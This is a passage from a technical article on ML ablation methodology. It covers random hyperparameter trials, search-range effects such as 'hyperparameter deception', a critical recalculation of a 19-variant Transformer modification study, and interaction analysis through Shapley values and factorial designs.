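The bands need many trials. A single trial beats the median best score of ten trials only about 7% of the time, so the calculation depends on the top 7% of settings, and a small sample contains few of those. In experiments with a language model, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 trials for each trial of budget to get a useful upper limit at 80% confidence, or about 63 trials for a curve covering budgets of up to ten trials and 125 for budgets of up to 20. Most teams can run that many trials only on small models.

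### Random hyperparameters

Random trials can also show how a component performs across a range of settings, without selecting the best trial for each variant. The team draws hyperparameters from the same ranges for every variant and compares the variants' average or median results. The hyperparameters still differ between runs, but only by chance.

*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) is an early example. It compared the standard LSTM with eight variants that each changed one thing, such as removing a gate. Every version had 200 trials with randomly chosen hyperparameters on each of three tasks (speech, handwriting and music), for 5,400 trials in total. None of the variants significantly improved on the standard design, and the forget gate and the output activation function proved the most important parts. The paper analyzed both the full set of 200 trials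 and the best tenth, to show how each version performed across the range of hyperparameters and when tuned.

The average depends heavily on the range. If a third of the learning rates make training fail, the average mostly measures how often each variant fails. The median is less sensitive to failed runs. Choosing settings at random also adds a lot of variance. Y's scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points across its range, so detecting its 1.4-point deficit with 80% power would take roughly 13 trials, even without seed noise.

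Testing every variant on the same list of random hyperparameter settings reduces the variance of the comparison if settings that work well for one variant tend to work well for the others. It also shows how often the component helps, because the variants can be compared at each setting. Variants with different optimizers need separate search ranges, since the same learning rate has a different effect with each optimizer.

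An adaptive search is a poor substitute because it runs most of its trials on whatever did well early. *ABLATOR* (Fostiropoulos and Itti, 2023) compared random sampling with an adaptive method for choosing among five optimizers, along with other settings, on a forest-cover dataset. Random sampling tried each optimizer in about 20% of trials, while the adaptive method tried SGD, the simplest of the five, in 76%. With 200 trials, that would mean 152 for SGD and about 12 for each of the others. The less-tested optimizers then looked worse than they did under random sampling. Adaptive search is designed to find one good configuration, but an ablation needs a fair estimate for every variant.

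Running more experiments on some variants than others also distorts estimates of how much a component matters. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), AI agents chose which of 10,000 experiments to run, and architecture accounted for 94% of the variance in the scores. When the analysis used ten experiments from each of 11 architectures, the share fell to 50%. The agents had still picked the settings for those experiments, so the 50% figure may not hold for randomly chosen settings.

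Failed runs can also bias a random sample after it is drawn. In a study of 2,337 trials, Fostiropoulos and Itti found that larger models ran out of memory more often. If the analysis drops the failed runs, the remaining large models are no longer a random sample. Rerunning the failed trials on a machine with more memory is better than ignoring them.

In the same study, the choice between average and best score can change how an optimizer ranks. On datasets where the task is to predict a number, RAdam's average rank among the five optimizers was 3.75 by mean score and 2.25 by best score, so it looks competitive only to someone who will tune it.

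### Two search ranges, opposite conclusions

The results of any protocol that involves a search depend on the range searched. One range can lead to the conclusion that A beats B, and another to the opposite conclusion. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this problem hyperparameter deception in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*.

In one comparison of SGD with Adam on an image classifier, researchers first repeated a well-known experiment that tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. SGD came out ahead. When they also tuned Adam's epsilon, a constant that normally only prevents division by zero, the difference disappeared. Confidence intervals would not have revealed the problem, because they describe the variation within one search, not the effect of the chosen search range.

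Adam's formula suggests why the result changed. Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been, plus epsilon. If epsilon is huge, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam turns into SGD with momentum. Cooper and colleagues ended up searching values between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$, where one would expect a tie, so the tie is weak evidence about Adam as most people use it. One search is better understood as testing Adam with its usual epsilon, and the other as testing a larger family that includes something very close to SGD with momentum.

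Their defence is to accept a conclusion only if nobody with a given amount of computing time could have reached the opposite one by choosing the search settings. For random search, they split the trials into $R$ groups of $K$, draw a conclusion from each group separately, and accept it only if all the groups agree. They prove that this works against someone with computing time $t$ if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

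The constant $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted searches may differ. No set of hyperparameters may be more than $e^\gamma$ times as likely under one search as under another.

The theorem depends heavily on that assumption. A search that fixes epsilon gives every other value a probability of zero, so the theorem does not cover the example that motivated it. The number of trials also grows quickly. If the searches may differ by a factor of two, each group has ten trials, and the opponent has time for 1,000 trials, the formula requires 320 groups, or 3,200 trials. Because of the square root, the defence needs fewer trials than the attack, but only when the opponent's budget is much larger than this.

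In their experiment, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version. They ran 200 trials per optimizer, drew small subsamples 10,000 times and counted how often each conclusion held. "SGD does not beat Adam" held in 79% of the draws, so they would accept it at a threshold of 75% but not at 80%. This checks whether the conclusion depends on a few lucky trials, but it doesn't test the choice of search range. For that, they recommend widening the search until performance starts to get worse. An ablation can follow that advice with a moderate amount of compute, and its write-up should specify which hyperparameter values count as the same method.

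### Learning rates instead of seeds

Some models are too expensive for any of these searches at full size. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. One run of the largest model cost about $100,000. After a wider search, Allen-Zhu trained each variant at its two or three best learning rates with the same seed, rather than at one learning rate with several seeds.

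The main component under test was Canon layers, which mix information from each token with the three before it. The Transformers with Canon layers also use a different position encoding, so the result applies to the combination. In four settings of model size and training length, Allen-Zhu trained the original and changed Transformers at the same two learning rates. The changed version won all eight comparisons at equal rates. Its worse run also beat the original's better run in every setting, by 0.6 to 1.3 points on an average of 13 benchmarks.

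If the change had no effect and the runs were independent, both changed runs would have a 1/6 chance of beating both originals in one setting and about a 0.08% chance of doing so in all four. The shared seed makes the runs less than fully independent. Counting each setting as a single comparison gives $0.5^4$, or 6%. The strength of the evidence lies between these two figures, and the size of the gains makes it more convincing than the 6% figure alone.

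Using a second run to try another learning rate makes sense when poor tuning is a bigger risk than an unlucky seed, as it probably is for the validation loss of small language models. In Wen and colleagues' tests, halving the learning rate raised AdamW's loss by 0.021, while changing the seed in the NanoGPT speedrun moved the loss by only about 0.0013. Benchmark scores are noisier. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments with 100 billion tokens, most gains from Canon layers were smaller than the differences between seeds.

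The trade has two weaknesses. With one seed throughout, we can't tell how much of the difference between two runs of a variant comes from the learning rate and how much from noise. Allen-Zhu also writes that the sweep shows whether the best rate lies inside the grid, but only the wider search can show this, because with two rates the better one is always at an edge.

The summary tables also introduce a bias, because they average the best score on each benchmark across learning rates, so one row can combine several runs. If chance varies each benchmark score independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two is 0.56 points too high on average and the best of three is 0.85 too high. Averaging over 13 benchmarks does not reduce this bias. The bias largely cancels between versions with the same number of rates, but it favors the rival linear models at the two smaller sizes,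 where they had three rates and the Transformers had two.

Allen-Zhu notes that the extra learning rate favours the linear models, which strengthens the finding that they are worse at retrieving information from a text but weakens the finding that they score higher on standard benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, the best linear models lead the best Transformer by 0.4 points, and an advantage of 0.3 from the third rate would explain most of that lead. At 8 billion, where both types had two rates, the lead was 0.5 points. Allen-Zhu reports every run separately, so readers can redo the comparison without the mixed rows.

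Repeating the smallest runs with a few more seeds would have helped with the close comparisons. A run with 1.3 billion parameters takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, compared with 40,000 for one with 8 billion. Three extra seeds for each of two small variants would use about as much compute as one large run. These runs would give a first estimate of the noise, although the noise in the larger models could be different.

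## A controlled study read closely: 19 changes to the Transformer

Even a study with closely matched runs can leave a lot of doubt. One example is Zhao and colleagues' test of 19 changes to the Transformer, which they modelled on a well-known study from 2021. They published enough detail for others to redo the statistics and see what each variant's code computed.

### The 2021 study

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues asked why so few proposed changes to the Transformer had caught on. They tested over 40 of them on a 223-million-parameter model with the hyperparameters fixed and found that most did not meaningfully help. In their main table, 15 of 51 variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, four of them by 0.01 or less.

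The changes that helped tended to be small (a new activation function, for example), to need more parameters or computing time, or to come from the codebase the researchers used. Methods developed in that codebase may have had an advantage, since their inventors had presumably made them work with its usual settings.

To see whether poor tuning had held the other methods back, Narang and colleagues tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its original loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. The best of the new configurations reached 2.265, so all 25 fell short of the baseline. Zhao and colleagues summarise this as 23 of 25 attempts falling short, but 23 is the number that failed to improve on the method's original 2.40.

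The check also partly supports the opposite view, because the best configuration closed 62% of the gap. Part of that improvement came from changing the method itself, by using 2 repetitions of the layer instead of 16 and a slightly larger model.

Narang and colleagues also argued that a useful change should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic", and that if settings mattered so much, a few variants should have "got lucky" with the shared ones. The argument about luck is weak because the settings came from T5, a model very similar to the baseline, so they were most likely to suit the baseline. The settings also weren't entirely shared, since the researchers gave a different optimizer to variants that did badly with the common one.

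### One recipe for every row

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and no tuning for individual variants. The score is the average accuracy on 12 tests of reading, knowledge and common sense. They trained the baseline and two variants with three seeds each, and the other 17 variants once. (The paper speaks of 20 modifications, but that includes the baseline.)

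Most of the changes affect attention. For each token, an attention layer scores the tokens before it, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Several other changes affect normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard size.

The baseline averaged 48.29%. The z column gives each variant's difference from that average, divided by the standard deviation of the three baseline runs (0.208 points). The last column is a recalculation and does not come from the paper.

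| Variant | What it changes | Difference in points | z | Recalculated p-value, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.47 | 0.06 |
| HybridNorm | Moves normalisation to after the feed-forward layers | +0.67 | +3.19 | 0.11 |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the vectors behind the attention scores | +0.53 | +2.51 | 0.16 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each layer | +0.51 | +2.45 | 0.17 |
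| ReLU² | Uses a different activation function | +0.49 | +2.36 | 0.18 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some heads mask tokens for others | +0.45 | +2.15 | 0.20 |
| Seven others | Various | +0.34 to −0.20 | +1.60 to −0.97 | 0.30 or more |
| Diff-Attn | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.50 | −2.45 | 0.17 |
| LayerScale | Multiplies layer outputs by factors that start near zero | −0.91 | −4.42 | 0.06 |
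| HyperConnections | Adds a second path between layers | −2.03 | −9.79 | 0.014 |
| AttnRes | Feeds each layer a weighted mix of earlier layers | −6.11 | −29.47 | 0.0015 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores by the logarithm of text length | −6.21 | −29.94 | 0.0015 |
| Sigmoid Attention | Calculates each attention weight separately | −16.12 | −77.68 | 0.0002 |

Zhao and colleagues treated a z-score above 2 or below −2 as significant, then applied the Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons. Two gains remained significant after the correction, Softpick (corrected p = 0.00015) and HybridNorm (corrected p = 0.027). All the losses in the table also remained significant except Diff-Attn.

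### Recalculating the significance

These p-values are too small because they are calculated as if the baseline's average and noise were known exactly, when both are estimated from only three runs. For a variant with one run, dividing z by $\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$ and using a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom corrects for this. HybridNorm's 3.19 becomes 2.8 (p = 0.11) and Softpick's 4.47 becomes 3.9 (p = 0.06), so neither gain is significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. By the same calculation, a change with no effect has a 23% chance of a z above 2 or below −2, so a table of 19 such changes would contain about four of these results on average.

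Three runs give better evidence for Softpick than its single-run score does. They scored 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, while the baseline's three runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. Zhao and colleagues calculate p = 0.0053 from these scores, or 0.10 after correcting for 19 tests.

Pooling the noise from all three repeated variants gives six degrees of freedom and lowers Softpick's corrected p-value to 0.01. HybridNorm's corrected p-value, still based on one run, is 0.25. Pooling assumes that the variants are equally noisy, and three runs of each are too few to establish that.

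The researchers describe Softpick and QK-Norm as the strongest changes of their kinds, so they probably chose them for extra runs after seeing the first scores. That can inflate an average that includes the first run. But Softpick's two later runs alone averaged 0.89 points above the baseline, almost the same as the first run's 0.93, and testing only those two runs against the baseline gives p = 0.017. Because only two variants got extra runs, this test largely doesn't need the correction for 19 tests. Softpick's gain therefore looks real under this recipe.

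The paper is unclear about what the seeds varied. Its main text says that each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, but an appendix says that the data order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the measured noise leaves out the effect of data order, and the gains might be less certain if that order changed.

### Normal-looking loss, much lower accuracy

Sigmoid Attention's validation loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, yet its accuracy fell by 16 points. SSMax's loss was 3.0% above the baseline's, and its accuracy fell by 6 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a ranking by loss would have placed both near the baseline, and they recommend testing such changes on downstream tasks.

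The recommendation is sensible, but the percentages make the loss gaps look smaller than they are. Loss rose by 0.058 and 0.074, four to five times the difference between the baseline and its rerun on A100 chips. A careful reader could have told from the losses that both variants were worse, but not by how much. For example, accuracy fell about as much with AttnRes as with SSMax, even though AttnRes had a loss 0.25 higher.

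The paper's description of the failures does not match its averages. It reports that Sigmoid Attention's score fell from 42% to nearly zero on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks. Those drops would lower the average by at most 11 points, but the reported average fell by 16. To produce that fall, scores on the other tasks must have dropped by nearly 14 points each. That average, 32%, is close to the roughly 30% that guessing would score.

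A model with nearly normal loss should not be guessing, so the problem may be in the test procedure. The formulas for Sigmoid Attention and SSMax both contain $n$, the length of the text. Training and validation texts always had 1,024 tokens, but many test questions are much shorter. If the code sets $n$ to the length of the current input, a 100-token question makes Sigmoid Attention's weights ten times larger than in training and SSMax's scores a third smaller. That would ruin the test scores without affecting the validation loss.

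This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the accuracy of these two variants fell so much further than expected from their losses. Measuring their loss on short texts would test it without retraining.

### What the rows actually tested

The study's appendix gives the formula for each variant, and several differ from the published methods.

Softpick is the most important case, because it has the best-supported gain. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the weight for a score $x_i$ as

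$$\frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\,0)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j}-1|}$$

Zhao and colleagues instead calculated the ordinary softmax weight, subtracted $1/n$ and set negative results to zero. If three tokens all have a score of 1, the published formula gives each a weight of 1/3, while the study's version gives each 0.

The published function also did badly at a similar size. Zuhri and colleagues found that it matched softmax at 340 million parameters, but at 1.8 billion, with the same hyperparameters as softmax, its training loss was 0.12 higher and its accuracy was 2.5 to 6 points lower. The gain in the 19-variant study therefore came from a different function and does not replicate the original result.

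The large losses may also say little about the published methods:

| Variant | Version in the study | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid Attention | Divides every weight by $n$, so none can exceed about 0.001 in a 1,024-token text | Subtracts $\log n$ from the score, so a single weight can approach 1 |
| HyperConnections | Adds a slowly changing average of layer outputs | Keeps several copies of the hidden state and learns how to mix them |
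| HybridNorm | Normalises the input to attention | Normalises three sets of vectors inside attention |

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, found that their version of sigmoid attention matched softmax in a 1-billion-parameter model, with average scores of 49.5% and 49.4%. They warn that dividing by a power of $n$ performs worse unless the constant added to the attention scores starts at a suitable value. Zhao and colleagues divided by $n$ and started that constant at zero.

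For HyperConnections, the study left out the mixing between copies because its shared code did not support it. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues found that keeping the mixing weights fixed instead of training them raised the loss by 0.021, which erased most of the method's total gain of about 0.03. They obtained that gain with ordinary 1-billion-parameter models. The 19-variant study wrongly states that the original result came from a 671-billion-parameter model and suggests that its own model may be too small to benefit.

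The description of SSMax also appears to contain an error. The study multiplies the attention scores by about 8 at the start of training and describes this as matching the baseline, which divides them by 8. If the code follows the description, SSMax starts with scores at least eight times too large, which could explain both its low accuracy and its later failure to train.

AttnRes is a different case, because Zhao and colleagues checked their version line by line against the original paper. Other evidence is mixed. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) also found it worse than the baseline, but perplexity rose by only 0.5% at about 1 billion parameters and 6.6% at 8 billion, compared with 39% in the 19-variant study. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a version working on blocks of layers lowered the loss by 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. According to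 *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 uses the block version throughout its 93 layers. The method clearly works in some settings, so the 6-point drop probably reflects the particular combination of method, model and recipe.

### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 variants at 3 billion parameters, with the same recipe and number of tokens. The larger models therefore had about eight tokens per parameter instead of 19, so they were at an earlier stage of training for their size.

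Nine variants finished, and each had an effect in the same direction as before. Seven were 0.9 to 1.7 points above the baseline, while AttnRes and Sigmoid Attention were 7 and 18 points below it.

All seven gains are measured against the same single baseline run, so they are not independent. If none of the changes had any effect, the baseline would still have a one-in-eight chance of scoring lowest of the eight. But it scored 49.89%, well below the others, which ranged from 50.83% to 51.58%. Even if all the differences among the seven were noise, the baseline would be about four standard errors below their average (p = 0.008). Some of the changes therefore probably help at this size, unless something went wrong with the baseline run.

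The evidence can't show which of the seven variants help most. Softpick fell from first to sixth, while QK-Norm combined with GeGLU, another activation function, rose from sixth to first. The paper reports a correlation of −0.27 between the two rankings, but its published scores give −0.43. With seven variants, either value is compatible with no relationship. The three best variants at 3 billion parameters all include QK-Norm, which would happen by chance one time in 35. That is a good reason to test QK-Norm further, but the pattern was noticed after the fact.

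HybridNorm, SSMax and HyperConnections failed to train. The researchers ran HybridNorm with three seeds, and training broke down after 2,800 to 3,500 steps each time, so an unlucky seed probably wasn't the cause. They blame the placement of its normalisation, which is known to cause trouble in deep networks. But all three runs used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have worked.

Also, the version of HybridNorm that failed was the study's own. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports training the published version with 29 layers without trouble. That is one layer more than the 3-billion-parameter model has, but the 29-layer model had only 543 million parameters.

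### A test of the method or of the recipe?

Zhao and colleagues did not tune each variant, arguing that tuning would bring back the confound they wanted to remove. They also cite Softpick and QK-Norm as evidence that changes that do transfer can succeed under the shared recipe.

Those two successes do not show that the other changes would fail under every reasonable recipe. Zhuo and colleagues provide an example of a result that depends on the recipe. They trained 550-million-parameter models with three ways of setting the initial weights and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

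| Initial weights | Standard normalisation | HybridNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.29 | 20.44 |
| Depth-scaled | 20.49 | 20.40 |
| Megatron | 20.44 | 20.00 |

With normal initial weights, HybridNorm appears slightly harmful. With the Megatron scheme it has a clear advantage, and it leads by 0.29 when each method uses its best scheme. A study that used the same scheme for both could report harm or an advantage, depending on the scheme.

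The effect of LayerScale also seems to depend on the training recipe. It lowered performance by 0.9 points in the 19-variant study, but Ramapuram and colleagues found that it slightly helped small language models with softmax attention when they tried a range of learning rates. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that its scaling factors may have started too close to zero for a short training run.

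The shared learning rate of 0.0003 may be too low even for the baseline. It is less than a sixth of the best rate Wen and colleagues found for AdamW at the same model size, although their models and batches were not identical to those in this study. This could matter for QK-Norm in particular, because Ramapuram and colleagues found that QK-Norm makes language models much less sensitive to the learning rate, and tests at a single low rate can't measure that advantage.

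### Which findings are firm

The study firmly establishes that none of the 19 variants, as coded and trained here, improved average accuracy by much more than a point at 1.2 billion parameters. Even the seven variants within the noise could still have small gains, because the pooled noise estimate gives each a 95% range of about half a point either side of its measured effect.

The drops for Sigmoid Attention, SSMax and AttnRes are far too big to be noise and remain significant after correction even with the strict calculation. The HyperConnections result is significant after correction only with the pooled noise estimate. These results apply to the code in the study. For Sigmoid Attention and SSMax, the size of the drop is in doubt until somebody checks the effect of text length.

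At 1.2 billion parameters, the gain from the modified Softpick is fairly well supported, but HybridNorm's gain is not. HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion with this learning rate is also fairly well supported. The broader claim that most recent changes to the Transformer do not transfer goes beyond the evidence, because the study used one recipe and did not always test the methods as published.

A few more runs would have settled some of the doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues write that two extra seeds for each of the four other variants with apparent gains, eight runs in all, were beyond their budget. At 16 hours each on one eight-chip machine, those runs would have taken 128 machine-hours, less than the roughly 144 used by a single 3-billion-parameter run, which took two machines about three days.

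## Testing components that affect one another

Zhao and colleagues tested almost all of their 19 changes one at a time, so their table cannot show whether two changes that each help would still help together. This problem remains even if every run has the same hardware and training length and equally good hyperparameters. A component's effect can depend on which other components are present, and most ablation tables report it for only one combination of them.

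### Measuring an interaction

Take a system with two optional components. Write $S_{11}$ for its score with both, $S_{10}$ with only the first, $S_{01}$ with only the second and $S_{00}$ with neither. The interaction of the two components is

$$S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}$$

The interaction is the second component's effect when the first is present, $S_{11} - S_{10}$, minus its effect when the first is absent, $S_{01} - S_{00}$. If the interaction is zero, the gain from adding both components equals the sum of their separate gains.

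Suppose the system scores 70 with neither component, 74 with either one alone and 75 with both. Removing either component from the full system lowers the score by 1 point, while adding either to the plain system raises it by 4. Both together raise it by 5, so the removal effects add up to too little (2) and the addition effects to too much (8). The interaction is 75 − 74 − 74 + 70 = −3, which means the components largely do the same job.

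The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the score, a point made in *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which uses this formula in an ablation plan for a recommendation system. Suppose two components each lower perplexity by 10%, from 20 to 18 with either one and to 16.2 with both. The interaction in perplexity is 16.2 − 18 − 18 + 20 = 0.2, a slight overlap. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and each component lowers it by 0.105 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction in loss is zero.

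The formula also works for a component and a setting. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, switching from normal to Megatron initialization raised the standard model's perplexity by 0.15 but lowered HybridNorm's by 0.44, an interaction of −0.59.

### Drops that do not add up

A mismatch between the total gain and the sum of the drops from removing each component is a warning sign. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports a total improvement of 0.0925 in the overlap between predicted and true land-use areas. Removing each of four components lowered the score by between 0.0018 and 0.0133, and the four drops add up to only 0.0284. The researchers conclude that the components overlap. This is plausible, but they never trained a model with all four components removed, so the weaker system used to measure the total gain may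 differ in other ways too. They also trained each variant only once.

Removing components one at a time can produce small drops in score even if the components work independently. In *NoeVera* (2026), a system that combines document search with simulations, no single removal lowered the score by more than 0.03, while replacing the whole control procedure lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. The paper infers that the gains come from components acting together. However, four of the single drops add up to 0.10, about the drop expected without any interaction.

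Removing one component at a time can also fail to show that a system has too many. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to evaluate its own steps). The agent answered questions that require several facts, and its answers were scored from 0 to 1 on word overlap with the correct answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model and ten seeds, the full agent averaged 0.177. Removing only reflection gave 0.181 and removing only memory gave 0.170, so neither seemed to matter. Yet an agent with only tool use scored 0.233, higher than the full agent.

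### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each component a single number: its average gain over every order in which the components could be added. In the invented example, each component adds 4 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so both get 2.5.

Shapley values always add up to the joint gain, and a component that never changes the score gets zero. *Concorde* (2025), which uses them to explain processor performance, notes that no other way of dividing the gain meets all of their defining conditions. *HyperSHAP* (2025) uses them to divide a tuned configuration's gain over a default one among the hyperparameters that changed.

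The average hides how the components work together. These three invented systems have the same Shapley values:

| How the two components combine | Neither | Either alone | Both | Drop when one is removed | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 70 | 74 | 75 | 1 | −3 | 2.5 |
| They work independently | 70 | 72.5 | 75 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| They work only together | 70 | 70 | 75 | 5 | +5 | 2.5 |

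A team that wants a simpler system could drop one component in the first case and lose little, but dropping one in the last case would lose the entire gain.

Liu calculated Shapley values of +0.177 for tool use, −0.029 for planning and +0.004 for reflection. Although reflection's value is close to zero, adding it changed the score in both directions in a sweep with one seed. It lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212 when added to tool use, and raised it from 0.217 to 0.271 when added to tool use and structured reasoning. The difference between these two changes gives an interaction of +0.126 between reflection and structured reasoning.

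Much of that was luck. Over ten seeds, the same four combinations give an interaction of +0.045, about twice its standard error. The change comes mainly from tool use alone, which averaged 0.233 instead of 0.284. Anyone who searches 32 single-seed scores for striking interactions will tend to find lucky runs.

Liu also fitted an additive model, in which each component adds a fixed amount to the score. It explained 92% of the variance, and Liu concludes from this that practitioners can assess the components independently. Tool use probably accounts for most of that fit, since combinations with it averaged 0.204 and those without it 0.043. An additive model can therefore explain nearly all the variance and still be wrong about components with smaller effects. The size of the language model also mattered. With 70 billion parameters, adding reflection to tool use raised the score by 0.072, although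 this result also came from a single seed.

### What each design can show

The designs differ mainly in how many combinations they need and which interactions they can reveal:

| Design | Combinations for $k$ components | For five components | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the full system | $k+1$ | 6 | The loss from deleting each component | Components that can replace one another |
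| Addition to the baseline | $k+1$ | 6 | The gain from each component alone | Components that help only together |
| Cumulative sequence | $k+1$ | 6 | Steps that add up to the total gain | How the steps would change in another order |
| Full factorial | $2^k$ | 32 | Every effect and interaction | Nothing among these components |
| Fractional factorial | A balanced part of $2^k$ | 16 for a half | Average effects and, in larger fractions, pair interactions | Which of several mixed effects is responsible |

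A factorial design uses its runs efficiently because every run contributes to the estimate for every component. With 32 runs and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each average effect is the difference between the means of two groups of 16 runs and has a standard error of $0.35\sigma$. For the same precision, a removal table with five components would need 16 runs in each of its six rows, or 96 in all.

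A component's average effect can still differ from its effect in a particular setup. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for translating mathematics into Lean, a language that a computer can check. Search raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average. But the four combinations that included feedback from the Lean compiler all scored between 58.75% and 62%, so search can have added at most 3.25 points to them. It must therefore have added at least 10 points on average without feedback. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a team that already uses compiler feedback.

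### Testing half of the combinations

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a fractional factorial design to compare five changes to a small language model. The changes were a gate on the attention output, the Muon optimizer, extra normalisation, a layer of specialised "experts", only a few of which are active at a time, and a hybrid that replaces most attention layers. Sengupta trained the 16 combinations with one, three or all five changes, using two seeds for each.

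Halving the runs makes some effects impossible to separate, a problem called aliasing. If each change is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the product of the five codes is +1 in all 16 combinations. The product for the gate and Muon therefore always equals the product for the other three changes. As a result, Sengupta cannot distinguish the interaction of the gate and Muon from the three-way interaction of the others, even by adding seeds.

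Statisticians grade fractional designs by resolution. According to SAS, a maker of statistics software, resolution 3 does not separate single effects from pair interactions, resolution 4 does, and resolution 5 also separates the pair interactions from one another. Sengupta's design has resolution 5. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used resolution 4 to test four aids for a coding agent in eight combinations instead of 16. The paper gives the example of two aids that help only together. Its design could detect that interaction but could not distinguish it from an interaction between the other two aids.

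In Sengupta's experiment, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098 on average, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalisation by 0.019. The gate made almost no difference. Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, which is fair for the total but less accurate for individual changes. If three-way interactions are negligible, the hybrid lowered the loss by 0.049 without Muon and by 0.024 with it.

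Adding a single component to the plain model can give a misleading result, as it did with the gate. Adding the gate lowered the loss by 0.019, as much as the extra normalisation did on average.

That result can also be used to check the design's assumption that changes interact only in pairs. Under that assumption, Sengupta's published estimates imply that adding the gate to the plain model raises the loss by about 0.001. The measured drop differs from this prediction by 0.020, about four times the standard error of the difference, so interactions among three or more changes probably matter here. The check is possible only because Sengupta also trained the plain model, which is not one of the 16 combinations. Other teams could add one such run to test the same assumption.

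Repeated runs were also essential. With one run per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects and got a standard deviation of about 0.020. Repeated runs gave an estimate of 0.0036, which was low enough to detect the benefit of normalisation and several interactions.

### Cumulative tables depend on order

Each step in a cumulative table measures a change only on top of the earlier ones, though the table looks complete because its steps add up to the total gain. *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) is a rare paper that compares a cumulative table with a full factorial. The model divides its internal numbers into three groups. As Abu Ayyash added six refinements one after another, perplexity went from 45.48 to 45.39, 45.22, 46.58, 52.44, 62.21 and 59.68.

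Abu Ayyash then trained all 64 combinations of the six refinements, which took just over three hours because the models had only about 5 million parameters. The table compares the two results. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Refinement, in the order added | Change from the previous row | Average change over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads aligned with the groups | −0.1 | −0.7 |
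| Separate normalisation for each group | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Groups forced to sum to zero | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Random removal of whole groups | +5.9 | +4.1 |
| Narrower model | +9.8 | +9.1 |
| Learnable angles between the groups | −2.5 | 0.0 |

The measured effect of the learnable angles depends on the comparison. They improve perplexity by 2.5 over the previous row, the largest gain in the sequence, but their row is still 14.2 worse than the original baseline. Averaged over all combinations, they have no effect. Abu Ayyash explains that the last three refinements were tested "on top of an already-crippled model", because forcing the groups to sum to zero had removed a third of the embedding's capacity.

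The factorial averages can also mislead. Separate normalisation worsened perplexity by 1.9 on average, but changed it by only 0.015 when aligned heads were the only other refinement. Most of the harm therefore came from combinations that nobody would use, because they include damaging refinements.

This also casts doubt on Abu Ayyash's claim that the effect of normalisation reverses with longer training. Abu Ayyash compares the average effect over all combinations after 2,000 steps with the effect in two of the best combinations after 20,000. In those two combinations, the effect was +0.02 and +0.07 after 2,000 steps and −0.02 in both after 20,000. A later version of the model had a standard deviation of 0.046 across seeds, so the reversal could easily be noise.

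The two tables also disagree on the model with only aligned heads, which scored 45.39 in the sequence and 44.75 in the factorial, although the paper describes the same seed and settings for both. This unexplained difference of 0.64 is larger than the first two steps of the sequence combined.

### Data, then architecture, then hyperparameters

Large models usually rule out a factorial design. The team behind *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* trained four versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, replacing first the data, then the architecture and then the hyperparameters. The average score rose from 63.03 to 66.95, 68.61 and 69.12. The steps look different for each group of tasks:

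| Task group | New data | New architecture | New hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and expert knowledge | +4.8 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | +3.9 | −0.7 | +3.3 |
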